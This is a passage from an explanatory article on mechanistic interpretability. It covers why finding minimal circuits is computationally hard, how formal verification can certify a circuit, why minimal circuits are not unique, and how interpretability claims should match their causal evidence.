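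Finding a small circuit that matches a network's output on a given input is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Requiring the circuit to match on every possible input makes the problem harder still. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation or patching changes the output is also NP-hard. These problems stay hard in shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that several kinds of approximation don't make them easy.

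Finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit is a less ambitious problem, and it is easy. In such a circuit, researchers know at least one neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour, but other neurons may be unnecessary. They search by removing neurons in a fixed order. The behaviour is present at the start and absent at the end, so at some point a single removal must break it. Repeatedly halving the range finds that point in about 16 tests for the 36,864 MLP neurons of GPT-2 small. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods such as ACDC, which delete parts one after another, find circuits of this kind. That would explain why published circuits contain unnecessary connections.

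Backups are easier to check for if researchers already suspect a small group of components. Determining whether a behaviour survives the loss of any few members of a group is hard in general, but ten components have only 1,024 subsets, so researchers can test each one.

The hardness results depend on unproved assumptions. NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm, one that runs in time polynomial in the size of the network, only if P ≠ NP. The results for shallow networks need a stronger assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. FPT contains the problems that become manageable when a chosen quantity, such as depth, is small. W[1] includes all of FPT, and most researchers believe it also includes problems that stay hard when that quantity is small.

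The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, no longer supports the claim that FPT ≠ W[1]. OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month. But the refutation does not show that FPT = W[1] or that P = NP, and Adolfi and colleagues state their results in terms of these classes, not the hypothesis. Faster algorithms for 3-SAT might help with circuit discovery, because its NP-complete versions can be translated into 3-SAT problems. The translation can make a problem much larger, though, so the practical gain is unclear.

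These results also describe the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they don't.

Proving that a particular circuit works is more feasible. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software that proves properties of neural networks. They joined a network and its circuit into one larger network and proved that

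|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ, for every input z in a chosen range

δ is the largest difference allowed. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, such as every image whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a given photograph. A similar proof covers the values that researchers substitute for the rest of the network.

In tests of small vision models on four image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by ordinary sampling stayed within the limit over the whole range of inputs, depending on the dataset. All the certified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. However, they took far longer to find, at about 50 minutes per circuit on one dataset, compared with 0.23 seconds for sampling.

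Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" has several meanings. In their toy network, six parts compute the following values from inputs x₁ and x₂, and the output is the XOR of all six:

| Part | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

The output always equals x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} gives this answer, and removing any one part breaks it. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works alone, so the circuit isn't minimal. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also works, and it needs both its parts. In total, five circuits contain nothing unnecessary, and {v₁} shares no part with the other four. So even a proof that every part of a circuit is needed doesn't show that the circuit is unique.

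Deleting parts one at a time avoids false minima like {v₁, v₂, v₃} if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when the replacement values cover a wide enough range. It doesn't hold for the usual score on the IOI circuit, since Shi and colleagues saw faithfulness both rise and fall as they removed connections.

Current verification software can't handle the largest models. Its guarantees also cover only small numerical changes around chosen inputs, not rewordings of a question. Even if someone certified a circuit for a three-hop question, they would still need to test it on held-out templates.

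### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers must also avoid overstating their results. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. The lowest level is association, such as whether an activation predicts the answer. The next is intervention, or whether changing the activation changes the answer. The highest is counterfactuals, or what the model would have answered on this particular prompt if the activation had been different. Evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher one.

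For the three-hop question, the main claims need the following evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Russia" is readable in layer 12 | A method that reads the country correctly on new questions |
| This activity affects the answer | An intervention that changes it |
| This circuit is sufficient | Its score with everything else ablated, for a stated ablation and set of prompts |
| The model needs this circuit | Ablation of the circuit, with a statement of what stays fixed and what may compensate |
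| This is *the* circuit | Searches that could have found alternatives and did not |
| The model generally works this way | Success on new entities and templates |

In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims with the methods behind them. Readers could take 53.5% of the claims to mean more than the methods support. Typically, a paper used patching to show an effect and then wrote that a component "encodes" or "computes" something, or called its result "the circuit".

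The figure is rough because a language model made the main classifications, and seven models that repeated the work agreed only moderately. Leaving out cases that rest only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording and that the underlying findings may well be correct.

The view that necessity is a counterfactual claim that ordinary patching can't establish seems too strict for claims about activations. A forward pass is deterministic, so researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see exactly what the model would have produced. One run is enough to show that the model would have answered "Washington" with a given head set to zero. It is much harder to show that the model would have given this answer if it had not identified Russia, because researchers must first establish that the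 activity they removed represents Russia and nothing else.
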